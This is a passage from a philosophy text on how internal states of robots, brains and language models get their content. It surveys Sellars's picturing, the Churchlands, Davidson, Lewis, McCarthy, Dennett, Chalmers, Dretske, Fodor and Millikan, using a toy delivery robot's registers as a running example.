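An engineer can describe the tape without any of those words, as containing an increasingly detailed picture of the robot's surroundings. In Sellars's example, a pattern on the tape can picture a flash of lightning without looking like one, because the pattern's place among the other patterns corresponds to the flash's place among the events around the robot.

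This correspondence depends on how the robot works. Sachs compares the tape to a vinyl record, whose grooves match the music because of the equipment that cuts and plays records. He adds that the comparison overstates the match, since an animal's senses probably discard a lot of information, as MP3 compression does.

Sachs thinks Sellars took the mechanism behind picturing from cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in animals and machines. Sellars owned a copy of Norbert Wiener's 1948 book on the subject, which explains how a system with feedback compares its actual movement with the intended one and uses the difference to correct itself. On Sachs's reading, Sellars's robot keeps its tape accurate by acting on its contents, sensing what happens and updating the tape. *The Role of Picturing in Sellars's Practical Philosophy* (Koons and Sachs, 2022) explains that the environment, rather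 than conversation, likewise corrects an animal's picture of the world.

The delivery robot has a small picture of this kind. The values of Y follow the order of the rooms, and the rules for turning depend on which rooms are next to each other. If someone swapped the strips of rooms 2 and 3, the picture would be wrong, and after hitting a crate in room 2 the robot would turn round one room too late or too early, depending on its direction. But the delivery robot keeps no record of where it has been, so it pictures far less than Sellars's robot.

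Sellars distinguished picturing from meaning. Picturing is a relation between physical things, namely patterns on a tape and events in the world. When we say that a pattern means *lightning*, we classify it with our word "lightning" because of its function. A word can also have a meaning without picturing anything, as "not", "or" and "ought" do.

In a 1950 essay, Sellars distinguished *tied* symbols, which respond to the environment by habit, from *free* symbols, which we combine according to rules when we reason. He argued that in people, some events inside the body must work as both. Otherwise what we see would not affect our reasoning, and our reasoning would not affect what we do.

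John McDowell, a philosopher influenced by Sellars, thinks Sellars overlooked the way statements about meaning can themselves relate language to the world. "The German sentence 'Es blitzt' is true if and only if there is lightning" seems to do this, so McDowell asks why Sellars needed a separate, non-semantic relation to connect thought with reality. Sellars regarded "true" as a word for what the rules allow us to assert, so he thought such a sentence only takes us from one assertion to another. He wanted picturing to explain how a system that follows such rules keeps track of its surroundings. An engineer would want to know the same thing about a robot, whether or not a theory of meaning needs picturing.

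### The Churchlands: translating a state and reading it like an instrument

Paul Churchland wrote his doctoral thesis under Sellars, and he and Patricia Churchland applied these ideas to brains and machines. His 1979 book, *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind*, argues that the inner quality of a state has no bearing on its content. He imagined people whose eyes respond to heat radiation instead of visible light. A hot stove gives them the kind of visual sensation that something white gives us. We want to know whether the word they apply to the stove means "white" or "hot".

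If we go by the sensation, we will translate it as "white". These people then seem to believe that stoves turn white when lit, that white things burn your fingers and that ice is black. If we go by the word's role, we will translate it as "hot", and most of what they say is sensible and true. Churchland thought the second translation was clearly right. The same reasoning applies to a register, so it doesn't matter whether the robot stores V as a high voltage or a low one.

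In papers of the early 1980s, including "Stalking the Wild Epistemic Engine" (1983), the Churchlands separated two kinds of content. We find a state's *translational content* by finding the sentence in our language with the most similar role. Its *calibrational content* is what we can learn by using the state as a measuring instrument. We calibrate a thermometer by finding out which height of the mercury goes with which temperature, and can then read the temperature from the mercury. We can do the same with a state of a brain or a computer if it goes reliably with some condition in the world.

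The two kinds of content can differ. For example, a community might believe that thunder is a god shouting. When its members hear thunder, they go into a state that we would translate as "The god is shouting", which is false. Even if they have no concept of electricity, an outsider can treat the same state as an instrument reading that means "There has been an electrical discharge nearby", which is nearly always true.

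For the delivery robot, V at 1 has the translational content of an intention to keep out of room 2, or perhaps of the belief that room 2 is blocked. Treated as an instrument, V at 1 reliably indicates that the switch closed within the last ten minutes, just after strip *b*, and less reliably that room 2 contains an obstacle. Calibration does not determine which of these an observer should read off, and the same problem arises for causal theories of content.

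Calibration requires much less of a system than translation does. An investigator can calibrate one state of a sea slug's nervous system, or one activation vector in a neural network, without knowing what the system does with it. Translation works only if the state has enough connections to other states and to action for its role to resemble that of a sentence. The Churchlands doubted that much of what happens in a brain would meet this condition, and they thought calibration would be more useful for animals and infants.

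They also used the distinction to answer critics who say that a computer's states have no real meaning. In "Functionalism, Qualia, and Intentionality" (1981), they argued that human thoughts have no *intrinsic* meaning either. Human thoughts have a role and correlate reliably with conditions in the world, and the same can be true of a machine's states. On this view, a machine could lack our thoughts because its states are connected too simply, as the delivery robot's are, but not because it is a machine.

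### Whether two systems can ever share a role

A state's role depends on its connections to other states, which have roles of their own. If every connection counts, a single difference between two systems could mean that all their states differ in content. A second delivery robot that remembers bumps for fifteen minutes instead of ten would have no register with quite the same role as V. People also disagree about what follows from what, so perhaps no two people mean exactly the same thing by "room". And no register in any simple robot has exactly the role of the English sentence "Room 2 is blocked", so on a strict view the translation is always false.

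Sellars thought that a word counts as a •red• if its role is similar enough to that of "red", and that how similar it must be depends on why we are asking. Similarly, chess players can recognise a pawn in a version of the game with slightly different rules. Sellars relied on this tolerance when he wrote about science, where a word such as "mass" carries over from one theory to the next even though people stop making some of the inferences they used to make with it.

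Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore rejected this answer in their 1992 book *Holism*. To say that "dog" has similar roles for two people because both infer "animal" from it, we must already have found the word that means *animal* in each person's vocabulary. If that word's meaning also depends on similarity of role, we need still more shared meanings to compare it, and so on. They concluded that similarity of content can't replace sameness of content, because we need some sameness to measure the similarity.

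The objection has less force if a translator can identify some parts of a role without mentioning content. This is easy for the two delivery robots, because a magnetic strip, a closing switch and a turn can all be described physically. A translator can first match the registers that have the same physical causes and effects, then work inwards to those that connect only with other registers. Matching is harder when the systems are larger and their inputs are less alike. A language model receives only text, and very little of its processing is close to an input or an output. Paul Churchland later defended ways of measuring similarity between whole neural networks that don't require matching states one at a time.

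This answer implies that content comes in degrees. V is a rather poor •I shall keep out of room 2•, because it can't take part in most of the reasoning that a person's intention can. How poor it is depends partly on which similarities we care about.

### Whether a machine can follow rules

Sellars defined roles by which moves are correct, but the robot's table lists only what happens. A worn switch that closes whenever the robot goes over a bump would also set V. If V's role is whatever the machine in fact does, then setting V at a bump is part of that role and not a malfunction.

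Sellars's followers have split over this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "right-wing" Sellarsians, including the Churchlands, who emphasise his commitment to science, from "left-wing" Sellarsians, including Robert Brandom and McDowell, who emphasise his views about rules and reasons. In the 1956 essay, Sellars wrote that when we call a state knowledge, we are placing it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing it empirically.

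Brandom points out that iron doesn't classify anything as wet just by reliably rusting in wet conditions and not in dry ones. A parrot that squawks "Red!" at red things doesn't thereby classify them as red either. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom argues that a person who says something is red takes on a commitment. Other people can ask for reasons, point out that the thing therefore can't be green, or repeat the claim on the speaker's authority. They keep track of what the speaker is committed to and entitled to say. The delivery robot's registers have more complicated effects than rust does, but no one treats the robot as committed to anything.

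McDowell has a more fundamental worry, that understanding a person's belief and understanding a mechanism are different ways of making sense of things. We understand a belief by seeing it as a response to reasons that the person recognises as reasons, and a mechanism by seeing what regularly causes what. On his view, adding more registers, feedback or robots to the mechanical description would therefore not turn it into an explanation in terms of reasons.

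Sellars's later writings contain the beginnings of a naturalist answer. He distinguished rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. His example of the second kind was that clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. Clocks don't understand this rule, but it applies to them, and it gives anyone in charge of a clock a reason to repair it. The rules of a language likewise apply to young children before they understand them. A machine can therefore be subject to rules before it can follow any. If V is at 1 because of a worn switch, that is a mistake by the engineers' standard.

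Sachs develops this into an account of rules as a kind of feedback. On his reading of Sellars, a rule is a generalisation that tends to make itself true, because members of a community correct one another when they depart from it. Picturing needs only one system in contact with its environment, while meaning needs several such systems that also adjust to each other. A machine could belong to such a group, and whether it did would be an empirical question.

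The delivery robot does not belong to a community whose members correct one another, because the engineers correct it and it never corrects them. Its standards therefore seem to come from the people who build and use it, as a drinks machine's do. A child's standards also come from other people at first, but the child eventually starts to correct others, including the adults who taught it. A machine that could give reasons for its reports, and get people to withdraw theirs, would be much closer to the child. Brandom could accept that such a machine made commitments if it and the people around it treated each other as making them. McDowell would still ask whether the machine recognised any reasons.

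Akagi reports a related worry about processes inside a single system, such as early vision in a person. Nobody teaches these processes or argues with them, so it is hard to see how rules of language could apply to them. Most of what happens in a neural network is like this, even if the network as a whole takes part in conversations. Ruth Millikan, another of Sellars's students, looked for the missing standard in a state's history, specifically in what earlier states of its kind did that caused them to be copied.

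## Interpretation: content as what makes the system's behaviour rational

Davidson, Lewis and Dennett used rationality instead of history as the standard for assigning content. On their view, which philosophers often call *interpretationism*, a system believes and wants whatever the best interpretation assigns to it. The best interpretation is roughly the one on which most of the system's beliefs are reasonable and most of its actions make sense.

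An interpreter has to state, in a language she understands, what would make the speaker's sentences true. A translation manual isn't enough for this, because, as Rawling points out, you can know that a French sentence translates a German one without understanding either. At the same time, the interpreter has to work out what the speaker believes and wants, because what people say depends on their beliefs and desires as well as on what their words mean.

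### Davidson: belief and meaning together

Davidson's essay "Radical Interpretation" (1973) starts from evidence that an interpreter could have before understanding a word. She can tell that a speaker, Kurt, *holds true* the sentence "Es regnet" on certain occasions, and that it is usually raining near him when he does. He holds it true partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes about the weather. If the interpreter knew either the meaning or the belief, she could work out the other, but she starts with neither.

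Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter assumes that Kurt is mostly rational and that his beliefs are mostly right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls the first assumption the principle of coherence and the second the principle of correspondence. When Kurt accepts "Es regnet" in the rain, the interpreter supposes that he believes it is raining and provisionally concludes that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining.

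Kurt's language has infinitely many sentences, so the interpreter needs a finite set of rules about words that together imply a truth condition for each sentence. The rules also help her reject bad guesses. "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, since snow is white and grass is green, but this doesn't give the sentence's meaning. A theory that implied it might have "Schnee" refer to grass, and the interpreter can check that Kurt uses the word around snow instead.

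Charity sometimes lets the interpreter attribute a false belief to the speaker. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Davidson's example of someone who calls emeralds "blue". The interpreter can decide that this person means *green* by "blue" and has a true belief, or that they mean *blue* and have a false one. Davidson thought either choice would do, as long as the interpreter stuck to it.

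Davidson thought charity was not optional, because if we could not find a largely coherent and true set of beliefs in a creature, we would have no reason to say that it had any beliefs. Avramides (2025) defends this view in *Charity Goes Deep*. McGinn (1986) objects in *Radical interpretation and epistemology* that if Davidson were right, traditional doubts about the external world could not arise, which McGinn considers absurd. Davidson willingly accepted that nobody could be wrong about nearly everything, so his critics have to show that such widespread error is possible.

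We can't apply Davidson's method to the delivery robot, because the method starts from sentences that a speaker holds true, and the robot has no sentences. Davidson also thought that a rational creature needs a rich set of connected beliefs, desires and other attitudes, and the robot has a handful at most.

### Lewis: Karl as a physical system

Lewis's version doesn't need to start from language. The interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl and can use Karl's movements, the light and sound that reach him, the charges of the particles inside him, his history, and how he would behave in other circumstances.

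Davidson kept to outward behaviour because he wanted to explain how speakers can understand each other, and speakers don't see inside each other's heads. Lewis asked which facts make it true that Karl has his beliefs. Facts about Karl's brain might be among them, so Lewis had no reason to leave them out. He assumed only that two people physically alike in every respect could not differ in what they believed, wanted or meant. *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* gives another reason to want more evidence, arguing that Davidson's interpreter cannot reach her goal with such limited data.

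Lewis proposed six constraints on an interpretation of Karl:

- *Charity:* Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire, with allowances for his evidence and training.
- *Rationalization:* Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way his body moves. Of the things he could do at a given time, he does the one with the highest expected utility.
- *Truthfulness:* Karl and the people he talks to try to speak truly and expect this of each other. If "Ionlay!" is true only when a lion is present, Karl wants to avoid saying it at other times, and he believes that there is a lion when he hears it.
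- *Generativity:* The meanings of Karl's sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.
- *Manifestation:* The sentences Karl is disposed to utter normally express his beliefs, unless he has a reason to deceive people.
- *Triangle:* Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Under Lewis's form of charity, Karl can be badly wrong if he has had misleading evidence. The interpreter looks for one way of learning from experience that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly the beliefs she assigns him. Lewis took all six constraints from common sense. He thought they define what beliefs, desires and meanings are, so a system has these if some assignment more or less satisfies the constraints.

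Lewis complained that Davidson relied too much on language. He preferred to work out a person's beliefs and desires first, using everything the person does and all the evidence they have had, and treating speech as one more kind of behaviour. The interpreter then works out what the person's sentences mean. The first step can apply to a robot that never speaks.

Lewis later corrected one part of this account in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), using the example of a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. One of its hardware states counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. We still say that a calculator in that state has the number in register 17, even if a defect changes what the state does in that calculator. Lewis concluded that Karl's beliefs depend on the interpretation that works best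 for Karl's kind in general, even if it works badly for Karl.

Lewis's correction helps with the delivery robot's worn switch. If the engineers have built a hundred of these robots and only one switch is worn, V means in that robot what it means in the others, and setting V at a bump in the floor is an error. But if every switch closed on rough floors, that would be part of what the switch normally does, and the correction would not make it an error.

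### Two ways to make sense of a detour

Suppose the robot hit a crate in room 2 a few minutes ago. It has since come round through room 4 to the edge of room 3, where it turns back instead of continuing towards room 2. An interpreter following Lewis needs to attribute to the robot beliefs and desires that make turning back the better choice.

Let *c* be how confident the robot is, from 0 to 1, that room 2 is blocked. Suppose that reaching a clear room is worth 10 to the robot, turning back is worth 0 and a collision costs *k*. Then:

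Expected utility of going on = 10(1 − *c*) − *kc*

Turning back is better when this is below zero, which happens when *c* is greater than 10/(10 + *k*). At least two interpretations fit:

| | The robot expects an obstacle | The robot dreads collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a collision, *k* | 10 | 90 |
| Confidence above which it should turn back | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Confidence before the bump | 0.05 | 0.05 |
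| Expected utility of going on before the bump | 9 | 5 |
| Confidence for ten minutes after the bump | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Expected utility of going on after the bump | −8 | −20 |

On both interpretations, the robot should visit room 2 before the bump, avoid it for ten minutes and then try again. But the interpretations differ on what it believes during those ten minutes. On the first, it thinks room 2 is probably blocked, so it is mistaken if a porter has already taken the crate away. On the second, it thinks room 2 is probably clear and avoids it only because it is unwilling to take the risk.

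The interpreter could tell these two interpretations apart if the robot made more kinds of choices, for example if it took more risks when carrying towels than when carrying eggs. But it makes only one kind of choice about blocked rooms, and the stakes never vary. Looking inside doesn't help either, because V is always 0 or 1 and nothing in the robot corresponds to 0.9 or 0.3.

Register U shows that the robot is not fully rational. Resetting U when the battery runs low makes sense, because the robot needs the charger badly enough to risk a collision. But if the battery runs low just before the robot hits something in room 1, U stays at 1 and the robot avoids the charger for ten minutes. The order of the two events should hardly matter to an agent that wants to recharge, so the interpreter has to treat one of these responses as a lapse.

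Lewis accepted that an interpretation may fit imperfectly and that several may be equally good compromises. In his postscripts, he suggested that we could then attribute only what the best interpretations agree on. Here they agree that the bump makes the robot more confident that room 2 is blocked, but they differ on whether the robot believes it is blocked.

### McCarthy's thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy reached a similar view by thinking about programs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) holds that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful if it helps us to understand, predict or repair the machine.

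He thought ascribing beliefs to a program could be useful even to someone with a complete listing of it, because we may not be able to observe its current state, and a simulation might be a billion times too slow. It may also be easier to diagnose a fault as a false belief and then look only at the part of the program that stores that belief.

McCarthy wrote *B*(*s*, *p*) for the claim that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. He doubted that anyone could define *B* once for all machines, so he set out conditions for judging a whole assignment of beliefs to a particular machine:

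- The beliefs include the obvious consequences of some of the others.
- They change in reasonable ways, through inference, observation or communication, and not too fast.
- They are as consistent as possible.
- Some of them set goals, and the machine does what it believes will achieve these goals.
- If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless it has a goal that involves lying.
- Some machines also need beliefs about their own beliefs.
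- The assignment is economical, with no more beliefs than the machine's behaviour and internal changes require.

These are close to Lewis's constraints, but the last one lets McCarthy exclude stones. A stone does nothing that a belief would help explain, so the simplest assignment gives it no beliefs.

McCarthy's simplest example of a machine with beliefs was a thermostat, which can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and has the goal that the room should be OK. This assignment meets the conditions that apply to such a simple device, because the beliefs come from observation and don't conflict, and the thermostat acts on them to achieve its goal. McCarthy added that it has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo and need not understand the concept "too cold". Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes John Searle, who called the claim that thermostats have beliefs his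 favourite exaggerated claim about computers. But McCarthy said that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is of modest benefit, since we can easily understand how it works without doing so.

He found ascribing beliefs more useful when his own house became too hot upstairs. He wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was wrong about the temperature of the water. Both were right. The controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. By asking what the thermostats believed, he could work out where to look without needing to know how either device measured temperature.

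### Dennett and the charge that belief is too cheap

In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett discussed the problem that if a thermostat has beliefs, it is hard to see what doesn't. He used a distinction he had introduced ten years earlier between three ways of predicting what something will do. We take the *physical stance* when we use the laws of physics, and the *design stance* when we assume that the thing will work as its designer intended. We take the *intentional stance* when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

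Someone playing against a chess computer usually has to take the intentional stance. They can't follow its circuits or program during a game, but they can expect it to see that its queen is in danger and to save it. Dennett thought that if we can reliably predict a system's behaviour in this way, over a wide range of cases, then it is a believer in the full sense, and there is nothing further to find out about whether it really has beliefs.

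For Dennett, attributing beliefs to something has to let us predict things that we could not predict as easily without doing so. His example of an attribution that fails this test is a lectern in a lecture hall. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that it will not move, but we already knew that.

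By this standard the delivery robot barely counts as a believer. An observer who says that the robot thinks room 2 is blocked can predict the detour. But with the simpler rule that the robot avoids a room for ten minutes after a bump, the observer can predict both the detour and when the robot will return. McCarthy would call the attribution of belief legitimate but not very useful. Dennett had no separate test of legitimacy, so for him the small gain in prediction makes the robot a marginal case.

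One difficulty is that the predictive gain from the intentional stance seems to depend on who is predicting. Dennett imagined Martians who know so much physics that they can predict people's every movement without thinking about beliefs. They would gain nothing from the stance, but we would not conclude that people have no beliefs. Dennett replied that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict each finger movement of a stockbroker placing an order, but would not see that countless other movements could have placed the same order. The pattern these movements share exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions.

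This reply makes belief less dependent on the observer, but still a matter of degree. Dennett accepted this and saw no point at which a thermostat with added abilities would become a real believer. He also noticed that a simple thermostat could control the level in a tank just as well as the temperature of a room. With more senses and more kinds of action, it would fit fewer situations, and it would be easier to say what its states are about.

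A system can pass the test of prediction however it produces its behaviour, so a machine that looked up every reply in an enormous table would pass as easily as a person. Lewis's interpreter could take this difference into account because she can see inside the system.

### Chalmers and the thought log

Researchers who study AI systems can often examine their internal workings as well as their behaviour. Chalmers therefore proposes a third version of radical interpretation, between Davidson's, which starts from behavioural facts, and Lewis's, which starts from complete physics. It starts from the computational facts about a system and relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, activation vectors, inputs and outputs, history and *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The interpreter must work out the system's propositional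 attitudes from all these facts.

Much research on neural networks looks for concepts instead. Chalmers argues that this isn't enough, because a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Even identifying the complete proposition wouldn't tell us the system's attitude to it, since the system might believe the proposition, have it as a goal or merely suppose it for the sake of argument.

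He asks researchers to build a *thought log*, a running list of a system's attitudes. In his example, a chess system has the goal of winning and judges, with 0.8 confidence, that it will win if it moves its queen to f8. It then adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. An ideal log would also record the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms responsible for it.

No log could be complete, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests recording only the most important attitudes, or only the active ones. A belief need not be active, since a person can believe that Paris is the capital of France while asleep. He suggests that a neural network's weights would encode standing beliefs like this one, and its activation vectors would encode active judgments.

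If interpretationists are right, nobody can check the entries in such a log one at a time. The chess system's move fits a confidence of 0.8 and an ordinary wish to win, but it also fits a lower confidence and a greater willingness to gamble. To check the 0.8, a researcher would have to see whether it fits the system's choices in other positions, and could also look for an internal state that varies with the system's chances of winning and affects its choices. Chalmers expects the whole project to take decades and thinks current methods achieve only parts of it.

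The log can also cover Chalmers's generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind. These include states that don't resemble sentences, such as a mouse's map-like representation of places. He still expects any system with goals to meet a basic requirement of rationality, because having a goal partly means acting in ways that the system represents as likely to achieve it.

### Interpreting language models

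Language models produce far more behaviour than a thermostat, so interpretationists have much more to interpret. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), consider the view that a model only passes on what people have written, as a library or a photocopier does. They argue that even new sentences can get their meaning from human text in this way. It is harder to explain on this view how a model can introduce a new name for something nobody has named before. If the model has beliefs and intentions, it can give the name a reference by intending to use it for that thing.

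Interpretationists can accept this explanation if attributing beliefs and intentions to the model explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that having these states would not make the model conscious or intelligent, because on this view very simple creatures can have beliefs too. People who think belief requires more may see this as the thermostat problem again.

Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein are more cautious in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Some of the evidence for such dispositions comes from games in which models choose between strategies. If a model's apparent goals changed whenever someone reworded the instructions, no single set of desires would make sense of its choices.

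Behavioural tests can easily make a model's abilities look more stable than they are. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) discusses experiments on whether GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could keep track of other people's false beliefs. It performed about as well as nine-year-old children on standard stories, but much worse after small changes to them. An interpreter who had seen only the standard stories would have credited the model with an understanding of other minds, and so would have predicted its answers to the changed stories badly. Interpretationists can treat this as a reason to withdraw the attribution. Millière and Buckner also conclude that researchers need to study the mechanism, because people and models can reach the same answers in different ways.

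Chalmers doesn't think wrong answers alone show that a model has no beliefs. A model that always gives the same wrong answer may have a false belief. If its answer depends on the question's wording, it may make different judgments at different times and have no stable belief.

It is also hard to say what a language model wants. Suppose it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". It might believe that Paris is the capital and want to say something true, or believe that "Paris" is the most likely next word and want to predict the text. An interpreter can distinguish these by looking at cases where the most likely words are false because most people share a misconception. A model that corrects the misconception seems to want more than to predict what people write. Chalmers points out that developers usually reward true answers in later training, so a model may come to value truth to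 some extent. He finds it difficult to say whether a model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, though he thinks models can represent at least the structure of the world beyond language.

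## Causal and teleological theories: content as a link to the world

As the delivery robot goes round its four rooms, register Y counts from 0 to 3 and starts again. Someone who knew only how the registers affect one another could read Y as the room number, or they could read Y as the season and V as a decision not to travel in summer. Causal theories of content build on the obvious objection to the seasonal reading, which is that strips in the floor change Y and the seasons don't. These theories hold that a state is about whatever it has the right connection to, and the hard part is saying which connection that is.

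### Why inner roles are not enough

Sellars could answer that his roles include the responses that lead from the world into language as well as inner connections, so a counterexample needs two systems that match in both. Suppose a company installs identical robots in identical buildings, one in Leeds and one in York. Each robot hits a crate in room 2, which sets its V to 1. A porter then clears the room in Leeds. If V means that room 2 is blocked, it is now false in Leeds and still true in York, although the robots have the same wiring and have received the same signals. The difference must come from which building each robot has been dealing with.

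Hilary Putnam made a similar point about people in 1975, with an example that Mandelkern and Linzen retell for AI researchers in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). On a planet called Twin Earth, the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a chemical called XYZ, not H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, people on both drew the same conclusions from "This is water". But Putnam thought "water" already referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the substances people had been using the word for.

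A defender of inner roles can say that people on the two planets share one kind of content and differ only in what they refer to. But if content is what makes a state true or false, this reply concedes the main point, because the truth of "There is water in this glass" depends on what "water" refers to.

Inner states that structurally match outside things still need a connection to them, which is why Sellars made picturing causal as well. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Nobody would conclude that the frog represents asteroids. Such matches are so easy to find that, if they were enough on their own, almost any state would have almost any content.

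### Dretske: carrying information

Smoke carries information about fire because there is normally no smoke without fire. The American philosopher Fred Dretske tried to build content out of relations like this in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He defined them by conditional probability. Suppose *r* is a signal, such as a register, and *s* is something in the world. By being G, *r* carries the information that *s* is F exactly when both of these conditions hold:

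P(*s* is F | *r* is G, and *k*) = 1

P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1

Here *k* is what the receiver already knows, so a signal can't carry information the receiver already has. Dretske set the probability at exactly 1 partly so that information would survive a long chain of signals. If each of ten links were 90 per cent reliable, the probability at the end could fall to about 0.35.

Suppose the engineers now fit a light sensor to the front of the delivery robot and add a seventh register, T. When the sensor goes dark, T changes to 1 and the robot backs away. The engineers want it to avoid obstacles before it touches them. Obstacles do darken the sensor, but so do shadows. In one month T goes to 1 a hundred times, eighty times because of an obstacle and twenty times because of a shadow. Then:

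P(obstacle | T = 1) = 0.8

P(obstacle or shadow | T = 1) = 1

By Dretske's definition, T at 1 carries only the information that there is an obstacle or a shadow. If a state's content is the information it carries, then T at 1 means "obstacle or shadow", and T is right every time the robot backs away from a shadow. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because every apparent error adds another "or" to the content. Ryder shows how long the list can get even for a thermometer. On this view, a reading of 10 degrees would mean that the glass is intact and it is 10 degrees, or that the glass has a small hole and it is 10.5 degrees, and so on.

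Accepting a probability of 0.8 would allow T to mean "obstacle", but it wouldn't rule out "obstacle or shadow", which would still have the higher probability. Dretske preferred to keep the probability at 1 but to measure it under certain *channel conditions*. T at 1 guarantees an obstacle if the building has no shadows, but it guarantees a shadow if the building has no obstacles. We can't choose between these conditions without already knowing what T is supposed to detect. As Ryder points out, people need good light to recognise tubas but darkness to recognise stars.

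Dretske also suggested that a state gets its content during a period of learning, when only the right things set it off, and that errors become possible afterwards. For example, the engineers could train T in an evenly lit hall containing only crates. Jerry Fodor objected that a shadow would also have set off the state during this period if there had been one. The training therefore linked T to anything that darkens the sensor, not specifically to obstacles. Engineers face the same difficulty whenever they train a neural network on a limited set of examples, as with the classifier whose training examples showed wolves only in snow.

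A further problem concerns distance. A crate blocks the light, the sensor darkens, the current in a wire drops, and T changes. T carries information about each of these events, most reliably about the ones nearest to it. Dretske's definition gives no reason to say that T represents the crate rather than the current in the wire.

### Fodor: errors depend on correct uses

Fodor's own answer, developed in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and *A Theory of Content* (1990), was *asymmetric dependence*. A cow on a dark night can make someone think "horse", but only because horses make people think "horse". If horses didn't have this effect, cows wouldn't either, but horses would still have it if cows didn't. So the thought is about horses, and it is mistaken when a cow causes it.

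We can apply this to T by imagining each link broken. If the lighting were so even that nothing cast a shadow, obstacles would still set T, as Fodor requires. But if every obstacle were clear glass and didn't darken the sensor, shadows would still set T. Neither link depends on the other. Both depend on the link between T and darkness at the sensor, so on Fodor's theory T seems to mean only that the sensor is dark, which is true even when a shadow sets T.

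The engineers might reply that they connected the sensor to T only because obstacles darken the sensor. If obstacles had been transparent, the engineers would not have fitted it, and shadows would have had no effect on T. This produces the asymmetry Fodor requires, but he meant his condition to concern how a system would behave now, not how it came to be that way. The reply also explains T's content by the content of the engineers' thoughts.

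Fodor's theory works better for states with many different causes. A person can come to believe that a tuba is nearby by seeing it, hearing it or reading a note. These routes share no sensory pattern, so the tuba is a much better candidate for what the belief depends on. Ryder observes that this helps with beliefs but not with simple perception. The theory might work better for T if sonar, the front switch and radio messages from porters could also set it. Shadows would still sometimes set T, but darkness would no longer be common to all of T's causes.

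### Millikan: what a state was selected for

Ruth Millikan used history to explain error in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). On her account, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that helps explain why there are more of them. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but animals with hearts survived because of the pumping, so a heart is defective if it can't pump but not if it is silent. For Millikan, what a state means depends on the mechanisms that use it. The state means that the world is in the condition these mechanisms relied on when they did what they were selected for.

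The mechanism that uses T makes the robot back away. Suppose the company produces robots in generations, each time copying the controllers of the robots that suffered the least damage, and that T first appeared by accident. Backing away prevented damage when there was an obstacle and wasted a few seconds when there was only a shadow. T spread because backing away from obstacles prevented damage, so T at 1 means that there is an obstacle ahead, and it is false when there is only a shadow.

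How often T is right no longer matters. Even if shadows caused ninety-nine of every hundred activations, T could have spread because the other one prevented a collision. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) makes the same point about prey animals, which may often react to predators that aren't there because a false alarm does them little harm.

If V had a similar history, Millikan's theory would support the engineers' reading of it. Avoiding room 2 for ten minutes prevents collisions only while the crate is still there, so V at 1 would mean that room 2 is blocked. Millikan also thought that the simplest representations both describe a situation and direct a response. V could then also be an instruction to keep out of room 2, and a translator would not have to choose between the description and the instruction.

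### Design, training or use

Robots don't usually evolve by natural selection, so something else has to give their internal states functions, and one candidate is design. If the engineers put T in the robot to detect obstacles, T has this function from the start, even if it never works. But then T gets its function from somebody's purposes, as a drinks machine does, and its content looks derived.

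Training is a better parallel, because connections that reduce a network's errors are more likely to survive. Unlike natural selection, training usually changes a single network and involves no reproduction, but Shea's theory allows for this. As Williams explains, Shea thinks that natural selection, learning from feedback and a behaviour's contribution to keeping the system going can each determine what counts as success. The last could cover use, if a company keeps a robot in service because T saves it from damage. Landau and Keren also accept that functions can come from learning, design and stabilisation, provided the states reliably guide successful behaviour.

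On a teleological theory, machines with the same wiring can have states with different contents, so inspecting the wiring alone can't reveal the difference. Suppose an algorithm trains one robot by penalising collisions and trains another, which runs on solar power, by penalising time in the shade. Both might end up with a register T that responds to a dark sensor and makes the robot back away. In the first robot, T means that there is an obstacle ahead, so it is false when a shadow triggers it. In the solar-powered robot, T means that there is shade ahead, so it is false when a crate darkens the sensor without casting any shade.

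### Swampman and copied weights

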